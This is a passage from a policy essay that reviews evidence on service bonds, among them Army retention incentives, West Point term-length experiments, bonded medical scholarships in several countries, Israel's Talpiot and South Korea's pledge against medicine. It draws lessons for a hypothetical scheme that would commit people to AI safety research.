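In 2007 the Army was short of captains and majors, and offered captains between $25,000 and $35,000 to serve three more years. Wardynski and colleagues put the cost at $500 million and found no evidence that retention had improved. Of the captains who asked for the money that autumn, 77% had already said they intended to stay beyond their first obligation.

A later evaluation found a small effect at a high price. Lockwood, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Economic Efficiency of the 2007 U.S. Army Menu of Incentives*, used personnel records to predict how long each captain would have stayed without the offer, and then simulated who would accept it. They estimated that the Army gained four months of service from each three-year promise it bought, about a ninth of the time promised. Each extra year of service cost $92,000 in bonuses. About 62% of the money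 was in excess of the lowest sums the officers would have accepted. These estimates depend on assumptions about those sums, which nobody could observe. The main reason for the poor result is that people who already plan to stay give up the least by promising to, so they are the first to sign. A bond for safety work could easily attract mostly people who would have done the work anyway.

The Army made a different offer to cadets who were about to become officers. If they agreed to serve three more years, they could choose their branch (infantry or aviation, for example), their first post, or a guaranteed place at graduate school. In the first four years, more than 4,000 cadets chose a branch or post, promising over 12,000 extra years of service at no cost to the Army. Wardynski and colleagues projected that the full programme would raise the share of officers still serving after eight years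 from 47% to more than 69%.

Wardynski helped create this programme, so he isn't a neutral judge of how it compares with the bonus. Much of the projected rise is also automatic, because a West Point graduate who has promised eight years must normally still be serving in the eighth, whether content or not. The same monograph notes that officers who did not get their preferred branch or post left at about the usual rate, which suggests that the extra promise kept people in more than greater job satisfaction did.

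There is little later evidence on the programme. Reutter and colleagues report that the Army had largely solved its shortage of junior and mid-level officers by 2018. They give the programme some of the credit, but the Army had also shrunk and was sending fewer people abroad. In 2024 Spain was asking for the return of the graduate school option. Still, letting people choose a post cost the Army little because it had to fill the post anyway, a clear advantage over cash incentives. A research sponsor could offer people a choice of project or city in return for a longer commitment.

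### Asking people how long they will serve

Cadets' own plans are almost useless for predicting who will stay, so a sponsor probably couldn't avoid these problems by choosing people who say they want a long career. Wardynski and colleagues reported that 23% of cadets planned to serve beyond their obligation, 34% planned to leave when it ended and 43% were unsure. About half of each group stayed. These cadets were near the end of four years of military education and knew far more about the job than most people who sign a service bond.

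Applicants also have a reason to exaggerate how long they are willing to serve. In 2019–20 West Point asked applicants whether they would prefer a five-year or a six-year term. The form offered no advantage for choosing six years, but 59% chose it, probably because they thought it would look good. Those applicants had lower leadership and fitness scores on average, so they may have felt more need to impress.

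West Point then ran an experiment with 200 qualified applicants who had said they preferred a six-year term. It offered a random half a place with a six-year term and the other half a place with the usual five-year term. Reutter and colleagues report that 85% of those offered five years accepted, compared with 77% of those offered six. If the length of the term made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

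The difference was greater among applicants in the top half by academic score, of whom 85% accepted five years of service but only 62% accepted six. This gap is much less likely to be due to chance. Acceptance fell so little overall that the extra year can hardly have deterred the lower half. Acceptance also fell more among women (18 percentage points) and non-white applicants (17 points) than in the group as a whole, though these gaps are less certain.

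Reutter and colleagues suggest from this that a six-year term would reduce applications by 8%. But the experiment measured whether people accepted a place, not whether they applied, so the figure holds only if several unmeasured effects cancel out. The sample was also small and came from one academy, partly because West Point wanted to limit complaints from former cadets. The experiment also excluded everyone who had said they preferred five years, and a sixth year would presumably deter them more.

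Stronger evidence that long terms deter able people comes from Army aviation. In June 2020 the Army raised the obligation for its aviators from six years to ten. By then, West Point's class of 2021 had ranked the Army's branches by preference four times and had two more rankings to submit. In *The Effect of Service-Length Obligations on Occupational Selection*, Redman and Greenberg (2024) compared how the class's preferences changed after the announcement with how those of the classes of 2015 to 2020 had changed at the same stage. This difference-in-differences method accounts for how cadets' preferences ordinarily shift as the final choice approaches.

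The longer obligation reduced the share of cadets who put aviation first by 4.1 percentage points, from 18.5%. It raised the share who put aviation among their last three choices by 6.9 points, from 8.9%. Aviation's popularity fell most among cadets with above-average grades, aviation talent scores and scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test. Cadets may also have been reacting to the pandemic, which had just devastated the airlines that many military pilots later join.

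Older studies that Reutter and colleagues cite are less consistent. An analysis of Air Force Academy graduates from 1985 to 2000 found that longer pilot obligations deterred the best students most, while a Navy study in 2000 found no sign that longer obligations had lowered the quality of its pilots. Still, the newer evidence fits the leaving condition's prediction that those with the best alternatives are the least willing to promise extra years. The cadets who avoided aviation remained in the Army, whereas an enhanced person who rejected a ten-year bond might do no safety work at all.

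### Letting applicants bid

IDA's study proposes a way to find out how long each applicant is willing to serve. Applicants would submit sealed bids of zero to three years beyond the usual five. A longer bid would improve their chance of admission, but anyone admitted would have to serve the term they had bid, so applicants would have a reason not to exaggerate. The academy would announce in advance how much it valued each extra year. In one hypothetical example, a year counts for as much as ten points on the SAT. An outstanding applicant could bid no extra years and still get in, while a weaker one could compete by offering more.

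In theory, such an auction gives the academy the best combination of quality and years, provided that applicants know what they are offering. But some would be only sixteen, bidding years of service that begin almost a decade later. Reutter and colleagues warn of a winner's curse, in which the highest bids come from the people who most overestimate how much they will like military life. Resentful officers would then owe the Army the most years. Classmates might look down on those who had needed to bid high, families might suspect unfairness, and service could feel like a commercial transaction.

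The study therefore also suggests waiting until students have spent some time at the academy, then offering them something they want, such as study abroad, in return for an extra year or more of service. They would know themselves and the job better by then, although the figures on cadets' plans suggest they would still often be wrong. A bidding system would have a further drawback for enhanced people, because the most able, whose work the sponsor most wanted, would have the least need to bid and so would owe the fewest years.

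### An officer released on grounds of conscience

Sometimes a bonded person comes to believe that the work itself is wrong. Michael Izbicki graduated from the Naval Academy in 2008, near the top of his class. Soon afterwards, while training for submarines, he answered on a psychological exam that he could not launch a nuclear missile if ordered to (Vitello, 2011, *Midshipman, Then Pacifist*). In *My conscientious objector discharge* (2012), Izbicki writes that he became a pacifist gradually.

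American forces can release someone who has "a firm, fixed and sincere objection to participation in war in any form". Izbicki applied twice for release on these grounds. Navy chaplains and civilian clergy vouched for his sincerity, but the Navy refused both times. According to the ACLU of Connecticut, a civil liberties group that represented him, the investigating officer compared Quakers, with whom Izbicki had worshipped, to a suicidal cult. In November 2010 his lawyers asked a federal court to order his release. The Navy then reconsidered and gave him an honourable discharge in February 2011.

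Izbicki still had to repay the part of his education that he had not worked off. The Navy bases the sum on the cost of the education and how much of the obligation remains, and doesn't reclaim wages, according to The Day's *Navy has granted conscientious objector status to 52 since 2003*. A degree from the Naval Academy cost about $159,000. Someone released a little over halfway through a five-year term would owe roughly $70,000 of that, and Izbicki also had a master's degree in computer science. He had told the Navy throughout that he was willing to repay.

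Seven naval officers applied for conscientious objector status between 2003 and early 2011, and the Navy eventually released all of them. Over almost the same period it approved 45 of 84 applications from enlisted sailors. One of the officers, Izbicki, was released only after two applications and a lawsuit, and his case file ran to more than 1,000 pages. The rule requires an objection to all war, so it would not have helped an officer who objected only to nuclear weapons. A researcher bound to safety work might develop a similarly narrow objection, for example by concluding that one project was making AI more dangerous, and a release clause modelled on the military rule would not cover that person.

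## Do doctors on bonded scholarships serve their time?

When someone breaks a bond, a health ministry, unlike an army, can usually only ask for money. Medical scholarships are therefore a better guide than military academies to how many people a charity or research institute could expect to keep. Bärnighausen and Bloom's review covers most of the older evidence. It includes 43 studies, 34 of them American, of programmes that began between 1930 and 1998. Researchers did not randomly assign people to a bond in any of these studies.

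### How many serve

For 25 programmes, Bärnighausen and Bloom could calculate the share of available participants who had served or were serving. The average was 71% (95% confidence interval 60% to 80%), and individual programmes ranged from 33% to 100%.

That average makes the programmes look better than they were, because it counts doctors who were only partway through their service and might still leave, and omits people who never qualified. *Additional file 2*, the table of studies published with the review, covers a rural loan programme in North Carolina that 320 students joined between 1945 and 1963. By the end of that period, 120 were still in training or in the military, 46 had dropped out or failed, and 13 had withdrawn from the programme or died. Of the remaining 141, 106 (75%) had served or were serving. But those 106 were only 53% of the 200 people no longer in training or the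 military.

Most doctors who didn't serve repaid the money instead. In 11 American state programmes studied in 1971, 60% of 1,089 doctors had served or started to, 37% had repaid and about 3% had defaulted. In Ontario, 53% served and 47% repaid. Repayment reimbursed the sponsors but left the rural districts without a doctor.

Programmes that allowed a buy-out averaged 67%, compared with 84% for those that did not. Only four programmes had no buy-out, and results varied so much between programmes that chance could easily have produced the gap (p = 0.65). Bärnighausen and Bloom suggest that people who have decided not to serve will leave whatever the terms, but four programmes are too few to establish that either.

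### Would they have gone anyway?

Thirteen of the studies measured whether bonded doctors were more likely than others to work in any underserved area, and 11 found that they were. A rural cadetship in New South Wales, Australia, had 153 medical graduates, of whom 87% served or started to serve. Of those who had finished their service by 2004, 43% were then working in rural areas, compared with 21% of all Australian practitioners.

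Such gaps may be selection effects. People who already want to be country doctors have the most reason to apply for a rural scholarship, and they might have worked in the same places for just as long without the money. One scholarship in *Additional file 2* had no bond. It paid for American Indian students to train in the health sciences and only encouraged them to work in or near the Navajo reservation. Of the 76 who were available for work, 56 (74%) worked there, slightly more than the average for the bonded programmes. These students presumably had unusually strong ties to the place, but the result shows that many people may serve without being obliged to.

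Two studies of the US National Health Service Corps, a federal programme that places doctors in areas short of them, tried to allow for such differences by adjusting for where doctors had grown up and whether, before medical school, they had wanted to work in an underserved area. Doctors who had been in the Corps still had 2.2 to 3.7 times the odds of working with underserved patients or in underserved areas. A third study tried to model the decision to join, using features of each doctor's medical school, and found that Corps doctors were significantly more likely to work in shortage areas in only one of three groups of graduates. Bärnighausen and Bloom doubt that this method works, because students who want to practise in rural areas may also choose particular schools. They conclude that nobody has shown that the programmes increased the supply of health workers. A better test would randomise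 the offer of a bond, as West Point later did with the length of its term.

The evidence that bonded doctors are less likely to stay at their first site is weaker than the review suggests. It reports lower retention in six of seven comparisons. One of the six is a 2004 study of American state programmes by Pathman and colleagues, with a hazard ratio of 0.70. The review treats this as lower retention, but *A systematic review of strategies to recruit and retain primary care doctors* gives the same figure as the hazard of leaving, which means bonded doctors left more slowly. After four years, 71% of them were still in their first practice, compared with 61% of other doctors. The other five studies all concern the Corps, so the high turnover may be a fault of that programme and not of bonds in general.

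A high completion rate also does not prove that a district gains doctors overall, because bonded doctors may take the place of others who would have come. In northern Ontario, one study attributed an increase in doctors between 1966 and 1972 to a bonding programme. Another found that the gap between the region and the rest of the province had narrowed little by 1986. Abolishing the Corps would reduce the number of doctors in underserved communities by about 10%, according to one estimate. Bonded safety researchers could likewise take posts that other people would have filled.

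### Jichi Medical University

Japan's national government and its 47 prefectures founded Jichi Medical University in 1972 to train rural doctors. It takes two or three students from each prefecture and lends them the cost of their education. Graduates owe nine years of service in their home prefecture, including four or five at rural or remote institutions. They serve as public employees and the prefecture's governor decides where they work, according to *Post-obligation physician retention among Jichi Medical University graduates in Okinawa prefecture, Japan*. Those who finish don't have to repay the loan.

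Nearly all of them finish. Of the 1,477 people who had graduated by 1991, 85% had completed their service by 2000 and another 9% were still working under extended contracts. Only 5% had dissolved their contracts, and researchers could not contact the other 2%. The latest follow-up, *A Contract-based System for Physician Practice in Their Home Region in Japan* (Watanabe, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026), reports that 97.2% of 4,534 graduates worked in their home prefecture during the obligation. However, the number of graduates not counted, 126, equals the number with missing workplace data, so this figure may mostly measure how many people the alumni survey could trace. The older figures are better evidence because they count broken contracts directly.

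Japan has also copied parts of the Jichi model. Most medical schools now reserve places for local applicants under a regional quota, usually with a scholarship from the prefecture and a nine-year duty to work there. Many prefectures offer a similar scholarship to students admitted outside the quota. Other students enter through the quota without a scholarship and agree to practise in rural areas, but have no legal duty to. Matsumoto, Matsuyama and colleagues (2021), in *Education policies to increase rural physicians in Japan*, compared all four groups.

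| Programme | Still keeping the contract five years after graduation | Cost of leaving | Working in the least densely populated areas in the fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jichi | 98% | $219,000 | 84% |
| Quota with scholarship | 90% | $123,000 on average | 66% |
| Scholarship alone | 81% | $123,000 on average | 53% |
| Quota alone | No contract | Nothing | 53% |
| All doctors | No contract | Nothing | 21% |

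The comparison between the second and third groups is the most informative because the scholarship and the duty are usually the same in both. The share who kept to the contract was nine percentage points higher among the quota students, probably because of how the schools selected and taught them. Quota students come from the prefecture, go through a special admission process and receive extra teaching about rural practice.

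The students with only an informal agreement were as likely as scholarship holders to work in the most sparsely populated areas in their fifth year. This result is based on only 49 doctors, and by another measure the agreement made almost no difference, since 45% of them worked outside the large cities, compared with 43% of all doctors. An unenforceable promise might have some value, but we can't tell how much from these data.

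Matsumoto and colleagues offer several explanations for Jichi's lead. Every student there has the same obligation, so they can keep one another motivated, whereas quota students are a minority in their class. The whole curriculum is about rural medicine. Jichi also charges people more for leaving and rarely lets them postpone their service. The study can't separate these effects, but the penalty is probably only part of the explanation. The $219,000 penalty comes to about $24,000 for each of the nine years of service. A new graduate who cared only about money would leave for any career that paid more than a Jichi doctor's salary plus that amount.

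Bonded doctors are less likely to work in underserved areas once their obligation ends. Watanabe and colleagues found that 71% of the graduates who had finished their obligation were still in their home prefecture in 2021, but only 12% were in an officially underserved area, compared with about 25% of those in the third to ninth years of theirs. In an earlier comparison, 11% of former Jichi doctors were in rural areas in 2004, against 3% of doctors from other schools. Those who had grown up in rural areas were more likely to stay there.

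### The National Health Service Corps

The American programme gave its scholars less reason to feel part of a common effort. From 1972 it offered scholarships to medical students who agreed to serve one year for each year of support, with a minimum of two years. It grew quickly to 2,380 one-year awards in 1979, then shrank to 40 multi-year awards in 1988 as budgets fell and officials expected a surplus of doctors. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *National Health Service Corps* (1994), a federal inspection based on interviews with 302 clinicians, describes how it worked.

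When scholars finished their training, the Corps gave them a list of vacancies in the neediest places, with three for each available scholar in a specialty. The Corps could assign a post to anyone who had not found one after nine months. Doctors generally had to serve a year before they could ask for a transfer. Those who defaulted faced what the inspectors called "severe penalties". More than half of the clinicians complained of inflexible rules or asked for more flexible ones. Many also said the Corps had told them too little about the posts.

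Other surveys found the same discontent. Corps doctors who started rural work between 1987 and 1990 were less satisfied than other doctors in similar places with their earnings, their clinical autonomy and life in a small community. The only thing they were more satisfied with was caring for needy patients. After about five years, 21% of the Corps doctors were still at their first site, compared with 52% of the others. Two-thirds of the doctors who finished their obligation in 1989 planned to leave their posts, and 61% of those planning to leave gave an isolated or otherwise unpleasant location as a main reason.

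Some doctors who left their assigned posts continued to work in rural areas. In *Beyond Retention*, Rosenblatt, Saunders and colleagues (1996) surveyed 258 family doctors who had held Corps scholarships and served in rural areas. An average of six years after their obligation ended, a quarter were still in the county to which the Corps had assigned them, and another 27% practised in a different rural area. A sponsor that cares about AI safety as a whole loses nothing when a researcher moves from one safety institute to another, so a bond that ties people to the field would suit it better than one that ties them to a single employer.

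In surveys of American state programmes that bond doctors, between 71% and 90% of participants said they would, or probably would, sign up again. Bärnighausen and Bloom credit the more popular programmes with matching people to suitable posts, preparing their families and staying in touch during their service.

Jichi graduates also have little choice of post, so the Corps' placement rules can't fully explain its troubles. But Jichi prepares its students for the work for years and then sends them back to the region where they grew up, while the Corps sent scholars wherever the shortage was worst. A reluctant researcher would probably be less useful than a reluctant doctor, so a sponsor of safety work would have even more reason than the Corps to let people choose their posts.

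### Promising before training or after it

In 1987 Congress added a loan repayment programme to the Corps to attract people who could start work immediately. By 1994 the Corps planned to make about 600 loan repayment awards and 400 scholarship awards. Scholarship recipients had committed to serve while they were students, whereas doctors who took loan repayments already had a particular job in mind and could choose from a longer list of vacancies.

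Pathman and colleagues' 2004 study of 69 state programmes shows how much this timing difference may matter. *Additional file 2* gives the average results.

| Type of programme | Completed their service | Repaid the money instead |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarships for students | 67% | 27% |
| Loans that students could repay or work off | 45% | 49% |
| Loan repayment and other payments to doctors who were trained or nearly so | 93% | 2% |

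Loan repayment programmes had the best completion rate, though their penalties were the mildest. *A systematic review of strategies to recruit and retain primary care doctors* reports that scholarships carried "hefty penalties" to discourage people from buying their way out, while doctors who abandoned a loan repayment programme usually faced minimal ones. The heavier penalties may have kept some scholarship holders in their posts, but they did not make up for the disadvantage of having to commit early.

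Bärnighausen and Bloom think that people's preferences change during training. A student who enters medical school hoping to be a family doctor may become interested in a speciality that needs equipment rural clinics lack. If the offer comes after training, people who would have regretted accepting it earlier can decline.

For the same reason, a higher completion rate doesn't mean loan repayment produces more service. Suppose 100 first-year students would sign a rural bond, and 30 of them will later decide to become surgeons in a city. A scholarship programme signs all 100 and records 30 failures. A loan repayment programme that approaches the same people after training signs only the other 70 and records none. Both get 70 rural doctors, but the second avoids 30 broken promises and the cost of pursuing the people who broke them. The scholarship might do better if its penalty kept some of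 the 30 in rural practice, or if it paid for students who could not otherwise afford to train.

An adult who signs a bond before being enhanced is more like a medical student than a trained doctor, because their interests may also change before the service begins. A sponsor could reduce this risk by asking for a short commitment at first, then offering more money for further years once the person knows what kind of work they want. But the sponsor would lose some of its power to keep the people with the best alternatives. Someone enhanced before birth could finish their education before deciding whether to sign.

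### Money and records in southern Africa

Sponsors can enforce a bond only if they know where people are working. In *Effectiveness of return-of-service schemes for human resources for health retention* (2023), Mabunda and colleagues looked for the records of 5,616 people whom South Africa, Botswana, Eswatini and Lesotho had sponsored to train as health workers. They had full data on only 1,056 (19%), of whom 22% had stayed beyond their obligation and 20% were still serving. The researchers could not establish which health facilities most people in the databases had worked in, or for how long.

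The same problem appears in Nepal, which gives students scholarships to private medical colleges in return for compulsory service. *Medical Scholarships Linked to Mandatory Service* found records of where and how long students served for only three intake years. A government with records this incomplete can hardly pursue the people who leave, and it can't learn which bond terms work.

Where records existed, they showed large losses. *Investing in health workers* (2024), Mabunda and colleagues' study of costs, found that two South African provinces had spent more than $33 million on 763 people who later defaulted. This was 47.8% of everything the provinces had paid out. Of these people, 334 never served and 429 left partway through.

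Students whom the provinces sent to study medicine in Cuba made up 6% of the defaulters but accounted for 29% of the money lost. Each student who never served cost the provinces about $244,000 if trained in Cuba and about $50,000 if trained in South Africa. A sponsor that paid for a few very expensive enhancements would run a similar risk, since it could lose much of its budget if two or three people left. But it would find a few dozen people easier to keep track of than several thousand.

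### South Korea's ten-year duty

South Korea is now trying a long bond nationwide. In September 2026 its medical schools began recruiting the first 490 students who, after qualifying, must work for ten years in the region that selected them. Applicants must have completed both middle and high school in the medical school's region or a neighbouring one, according to *'10년 지역복무' 2027학년도 지역의사 뽑는다…7일부터 490명 수시모집* (장, 2026). As in Japan, the government evidently hopes that local students will be more willing to stay.

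The ten-year commitment did not put many people off. 김 (2026) reported in *‘10년 지방살이’ 도 ‘의대불패’ 못막았다…지역의사제 수시 경쟁률 11.08대 1* that more than 5,000 people applied, about 11 for each place. Like the American military academies, the Korean medical schools can ask for a long commitment and still choose among many candidates. Although these applicants want to become doctors now, the American scholarships suggest that many could want something else by the time they qualify.

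The government also plans a national graduate medical school that would pay students' tuition and require 15 years' work in public health care. 서울신문's *학비 지원받고 공공의료 15년 복무…국립의전원 설립 본격화* (2026) describes the aim as relieving shortages in regional, essential and public medicine.

In 2020 the government proposed an earlier version of the policy, under which it would train 4,000 more medical students over ten years and send three-quarters of them to rural provinces in return for free tuition and scholarships. Trainee doctors went on strike that August over the increase in student numbers, according to press reports that Matsumoto and colleagues cite. Existing members of a profession may therefore resist a bonding scheme even though it doesn't bind them.

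The number of places is also a poor guide to the kind of care patients will get. Breeze in Busan's *South Korea's 490 Regional Doctor Seats Begin a Longer Route to Care* (2026) makes this point about South Gyeongsang province, where nobody can yet predict which specialties or hospitals will benefit. In Japan, bonded graduates were no more likely than other doctors to choose internal medicine or general practice. Similarly, a bond that fixed only where enhanced researchers worked would still leave them free to choose which problems to work on.

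Any benefit will come late. *Regional hospital crisis deepens in Korea as staffing shortages persist* (Lim, 2026) reports that hospitals outside the capital were still struggling to restore disrupted services in October 2026. If the new students take the usual six years to qualify, the first will start work in about 2033 and finish their service no earlier than 2043.

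## Can gifted young scientists be tied to a national mission?

AI safety research probably needs exceptional people, whereas rural clinics and army units can rely on competent, well-trained ones. A few governments have selected very able young people and tried to commit them to technical work. Israel puts several dozen a year through Talpiot, a military research programme. South Korea runs special schools for future scientists and penalises students who go on to study medicine. In the United States, CyberCorps pays for cybersecurity degrees in return for government service.

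### Nine years in Talpiot

The Yom Kippur War of 1973 exposed a gap between Israel's military research and what its forces needed in the field. Two professors at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem proposed a programme of gifted recruits to close the gap, and the army's chief of staff ordered it to go ahead in 1979, according to Globes' *Study: IDF Talpiot program excels in producing entrepreneurs* (2026).

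Israel's Talpiot programme takes at most 60 recruits a year from about 10,000 school-leavers with top results in mathematics and physics, according to ISRAEL21c's *The IDF incubator for Israel's future CEOs*. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Nurturing Future Generations* puts the intake at 50 and lists leadership as a further requirement. Recruits spend three years in uniform at the Hebrew University, studying physics, mathematics or computer science alongside their military training. They then owe six years of service in the armed forces or the ministry.

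This bond is a smaller sacrifice for a young Israeli than it would be for someone in a country without conscription. Compulsory service normally lasts three years for men and two for women, according to The Tower, a magazine about Israel. A man who serves three years and then takes a three-year degree can work where he likes six years after leaving school. Talpiot delays that by three years, and he spends the extra time on technical problems he might have chosen anyway. For an American or British student, the same agreement would add all six years.

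Recruits start at about 18 and finish at about 27. Brigadier General Benny Aminov, who heads military research and development at the ministry, told Globes that comparable programmes abroad select people at 27. By that age, Israel has had six years of work from its recruits, and it has also asked them to commit ten years earlier than those programmes do.

Much of the service is research and development. *The U.S. Can Learn From Israel's Cognitive Meritocracy*, an essay in favour of copying the programme, credits three Talpiot graduates with inventing a sensor system that became one of the army's main tools for finding tunnels under Gaza. But The Tower reports that many graduates command elite troops or naval vessels, or fly combat aircraft. This fits the programme's original purpose, because someone who has used a weapon in the field should have a better idea of what to improve.

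### How much of Talpiot's record is selection?

By 2013 about 10% of Talpiot's 850 graduates had won one of Israel's most prestigious security awards, according to the ministry. This is the best available sign that they did excellent work while they served, but it is weak evidence about the programme itself. The defence establishment gives these awards to its own people, and it presumably assigns its most promising recruits to the projects most likely to win them.

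Omer Doron, a Talpiot graduate, and Ilya Strebulaev, a professor at Stanford, studied about 50 years of the programme's records. Globes reports that around 25% of graduates became entrepreneurs and another 9% became professors at leading universities. About 3% founded a company worth more than $1 billion, compared with 0.6% of graduates of Stanford's MBA programme. Three of the four founders of Wiz, a cybersecurity company that Google bought for $32 billion, went through Talpiot.

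This comparison doesn't show what Talpiot added. A programme that takes the best 60 of 10,000 outstanding mathematicians and physicists would have remarkable alumni even if its training had no effect. Stanford's MBA students are a poor control group, because Stanford chose them at a different age, for different abilities and mostly from other countries. A fairer test would compare Talpiot's graduates with candidates who narrowly missed a place in the last round of selection. If those candidates founded nearly as many companies, selection would explain most of the difference.

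Israel set up Talpiot to improve its defences, but Aminov said that the directorate had not studied the programme's effect on them. More than 80 graduates have become colonels. At around 50 recruits a year since 2013, Talpiot would now have up to 1,500 graduates, so perhaps 5% or 6% have reached that rank, though recent graduates are too young to have done so. Graduates who founded companies still helped Israel by paying taxes and attracting investment. A funder of safety work might not benefit from such companies. A brilliant researcher who finished a bond at 27 and then founded an AI company could undo much of the good done during the bond's nine years.

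Talpiot shows that very able people will sign a bond and can do valuable work under it, at least when the work is interesting, their colleagues are equally able and their country plainly needs the results. I would not read it as proof that a bond produces good research.

### The Korean pledge against medicine

South Korea's gifted schools (also called science academies) and science high schools take students at about fifteen and prepare them for careers in science and engineering. There were eight gifted schools in 2026, and Asia Business Daily, a Korean newspaper, reported that the government planned to create about three more. Medicine is the most tempting alternative for these students. At Gyeonggi Science High School, a gifted school despite its name, the share of graduates entering medical fields rose from 6.7% in 2018 to 10.3% in 2020.

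In 2018 some gifted schools began to reclaim scholarships from students who entered medical school and to refuse them letters of recommendation, Asia Business Daily reported. Gyeonggi Science High School put such rules in its admission guidelines for that year's intake. It later reclaimed scholarships even from graduates who had been rejected by medical schools, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Failed but..." Gyeonggi Science High School Fully Recalls Scholarships from Graduates*. From the 2022 intake, every applicant to a gifted school or science high school in South Korea had to pledge to accept restrictions on going into medicine.

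The education ministry publishes the share of graduates who go straight into medicine or pharmacy. The figures below come from Asia Business Daily's *Science Academies and Science High Schools See Decline in Medical and Pharmaceutical* (2025).

| Year of university entry | Gifted schools | Science high schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.9% | 1.5% |
| 2021 | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 2022 | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| 2023 | 10.1% | 2.2% |
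| 2024 | 6.9% | 2.1% |
| 2025 | 2.5% | 1.7% |

The early penalties did not stop the rise. Students who entered gifted schools in 2022 were the first full class under the national pledge. They normally graduated in early 2025, and only 2.5% of them went into medicine or pharmacy. That timing is good evidence that the pledge had an effect. But the rate had already fallen by about a third the year before, among students who had started school before the pledge became universal. In the science high schools the rate hardly changed, because few of their students had been going into medicine.

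Repayment alone was too small a penalty to keep students from leaving for medicine. Asia Business Daily reported that Seoul Science High School recovered about 320 million won from 47 students who graduated in February 2023 and went into medicine or pharmacy, or 6.8 million won (roughly $5,000) each. Gyeonggi recovered about 4.1 million won from each of 24 students, and Daejeon Science High School about 640,000 won from each of seven. In the leaving condition, these sums are P, and g × n is most of the difference in career earnings between a doctor and an engineer.

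Han, in *8.5% of Graduates from 7 Gifted and Science High Schools*, reports that over a three-year period before the national pledge, about one in four graduates of Seoul Science High School went into medical fields. None did at the Korea Science Academy of KAIST, which is attached to the country's leading science and technology university. Han attributes this to the academy's practice of deferring the graduation of students going into medical fields, a penalty that parents could not simply pay. Students who wanted to be doctors may also have avoided the academy, so the rule probably doesn't explain the whole difference. South Korea's new regional doctors will face a similar threat, because the state can suspend or revoke their licences if they don't serve.

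### Routes round the pledge

A student who wants to be a doctor can avoid the penalties by going to an ordinary school. Lim Seong-ho, the head of Jongro Academy, a Korean admissions and tutoring company, thinks many now do. Others leave partway through. The number of students who dropped out of or transferred from science high schools rose from 57 in 2022 to 69 in 2024, but in the gifted schools it fell from 18 to 9.

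These departures are too few to explain the fall in the gifted schools' medical rate. Han's figures imply that seven of the schools together had about 700 graduates a year, so a drop from 10.1% to 2.5% means that at least 50 fewer students a year went directly into medicine. Most of the would-be doctors must have avoided these schools from the start, changed their plans or postponed them.

Students can easily postpone medical school because the ministry's figures don't include people who retake the university entrance exam. A student can graduate, enrol in a science institute as the school wishes, then retake the exam and enter medical school a year or two later. Lim describes this as a major route. When the ministry proposed in 2026 to review gifted schools every five years and withdraw the status of those that had strayed from their purpose, Edaily's *영재학교 출신 의대행 막는다지만…"N수생 대책 필요"* (2026)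 reported calls for measures on retakers as well. Such reviews might even make matters worse by giving schools a reason to care where students go in their first year but not afterwards.

The government's own plan for gifted education from 2023 to 2027 recommends that students who want to study medicine transfer to a general high school, according to Asia Business Daily's *9.1% of Gifted High School Graduates Enter Medical and Pharmacy Schools*. This makes sense if the aim is to reserve places for future scientists, but it does nothing to turn future doctors into scientists.

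Admissions figures show no sign of a surge into science among these students when the pledge took effect. *Talent Shifting from Medical School to Semiconductors* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that the four institutes specialising in science and technology, including KAIST, admitted 876 students from gifted schools and science high schools in 2023, 813 in 2024, 782 in 2025 and 844 in 2026. Admissions were highest in 2023, when the gifted schools' medical rate was also at its peak, and lowest in 2025, when that rate had collapsed. More of them may have studied science at other universities, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

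The recovery in 2026 probably has a different cause. AI has created a boom in demand for computer chips, and Samsung Electronics and SK hynix have been paying large bonuses. Nationwide, applications for courses in medicine, dentistry, pharmacy and related subjects fell by 24.7% for 2026, according to Financial News' *Is It Because of Tech Giants?* (2026). Edaily's *상위권 학생 '의대 쏠림' 완화…반도체 계약학과 지원율은 2배↑* (2026) found that students with the top school grades had become less drawn to medicine that autumn, while their application rate for university courses tied to chip companies had more than doubled. Most of these students had signed no pledge. Better pay for engineers, not the threat of a penalty, had reduced what they would give up by not becoming doctors.

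No student left the four institutes for medicine or dentistry in the first semester of 2026, compared with one, three and four in the same semester of the previous three years. A lawmaker from the governing party linked this to the government's support for science. But most such students leave in the second semester, according to 정 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 과기원 학생, 의대 진학 자퇴 올해 1학기 '0'명…국정 기조 반영?*. The numbers are also too small for a fall from four to zero to mean much.

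Would-be scientists do not seem to mind the rules. Financial News (2026) reported that science high schools received 6,282 applications in the round that closed in September 2026, the most in 11 years and about 3.4 for each place. The pledge may therefore work mainly as a filter, putting off people who already want to be doctors and few others. A pledge can do this even if it would hardly restrain someone who later changed their mind.

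### Public money and a choice made at fifteen

Supporters of the penalties argue that the state founded these schools to produce scientists and pays part of the cost, so a student who uses that education to become a doctor has taken the money for something else. Repaying the money largely resolves this complaint, even though the sums are small. But the student can't return the place, which might have gone to an applicant the school rejected. That is a stronger reason to go beyond repayment and delay a student's graduation or withhold a recommendation.

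On the other side, the students chose at about fifteen. A fifteen-year-old who is good at mathematics has seen little of research or medicine, and may have applied because a teacher or parent suggested it. American medical students change their minds often enough after signing a bond in their twenties. It seems unreasonable to expect better judgement from someone younger, or to treat a new interest in medicine as a breach of faith.

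I think the reply is a good argument against heavy penalties, but not against the whole scheme. A student who changes their mind can transfer, and the restrictions cover only medicine and pharmacy, so a graduate who becomes a lawyer or a banker breaks no promise. Gyeonggi's decision to take back money from failed applicants is much harder to defend, because they had not become doctors and might still become scientists.

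The pledge's narrowness also makes it a weak way to get research done. Success is judged by where students enrol, so a reluctant physicist who would rather have been a surgeon counts as a success. None of the Korean figures measure whether the pledge led to better science. A similar promise in AI might forbid someone to work on making AI systems more powerful. A sponsor could check this more easily than effort on safety research, but the person could keep the promise by leaving AI altogether, without doing any safety research.

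### CyberCorps and the missing jobs

The CyberCorps Scholarship for Service is closer to AI safety in its subject. It pays tuition and a stipend for students of cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. The National Science Foundation runs it with the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of Personnel Management. According to CyberMaterial, a cybersecurity news site, students must complete a government internship and then work for the government for as long as they held the scholarship. If they don't find a qualifying job within 18 months of graduating, the grant becomes a loan, often of more than $100,000.

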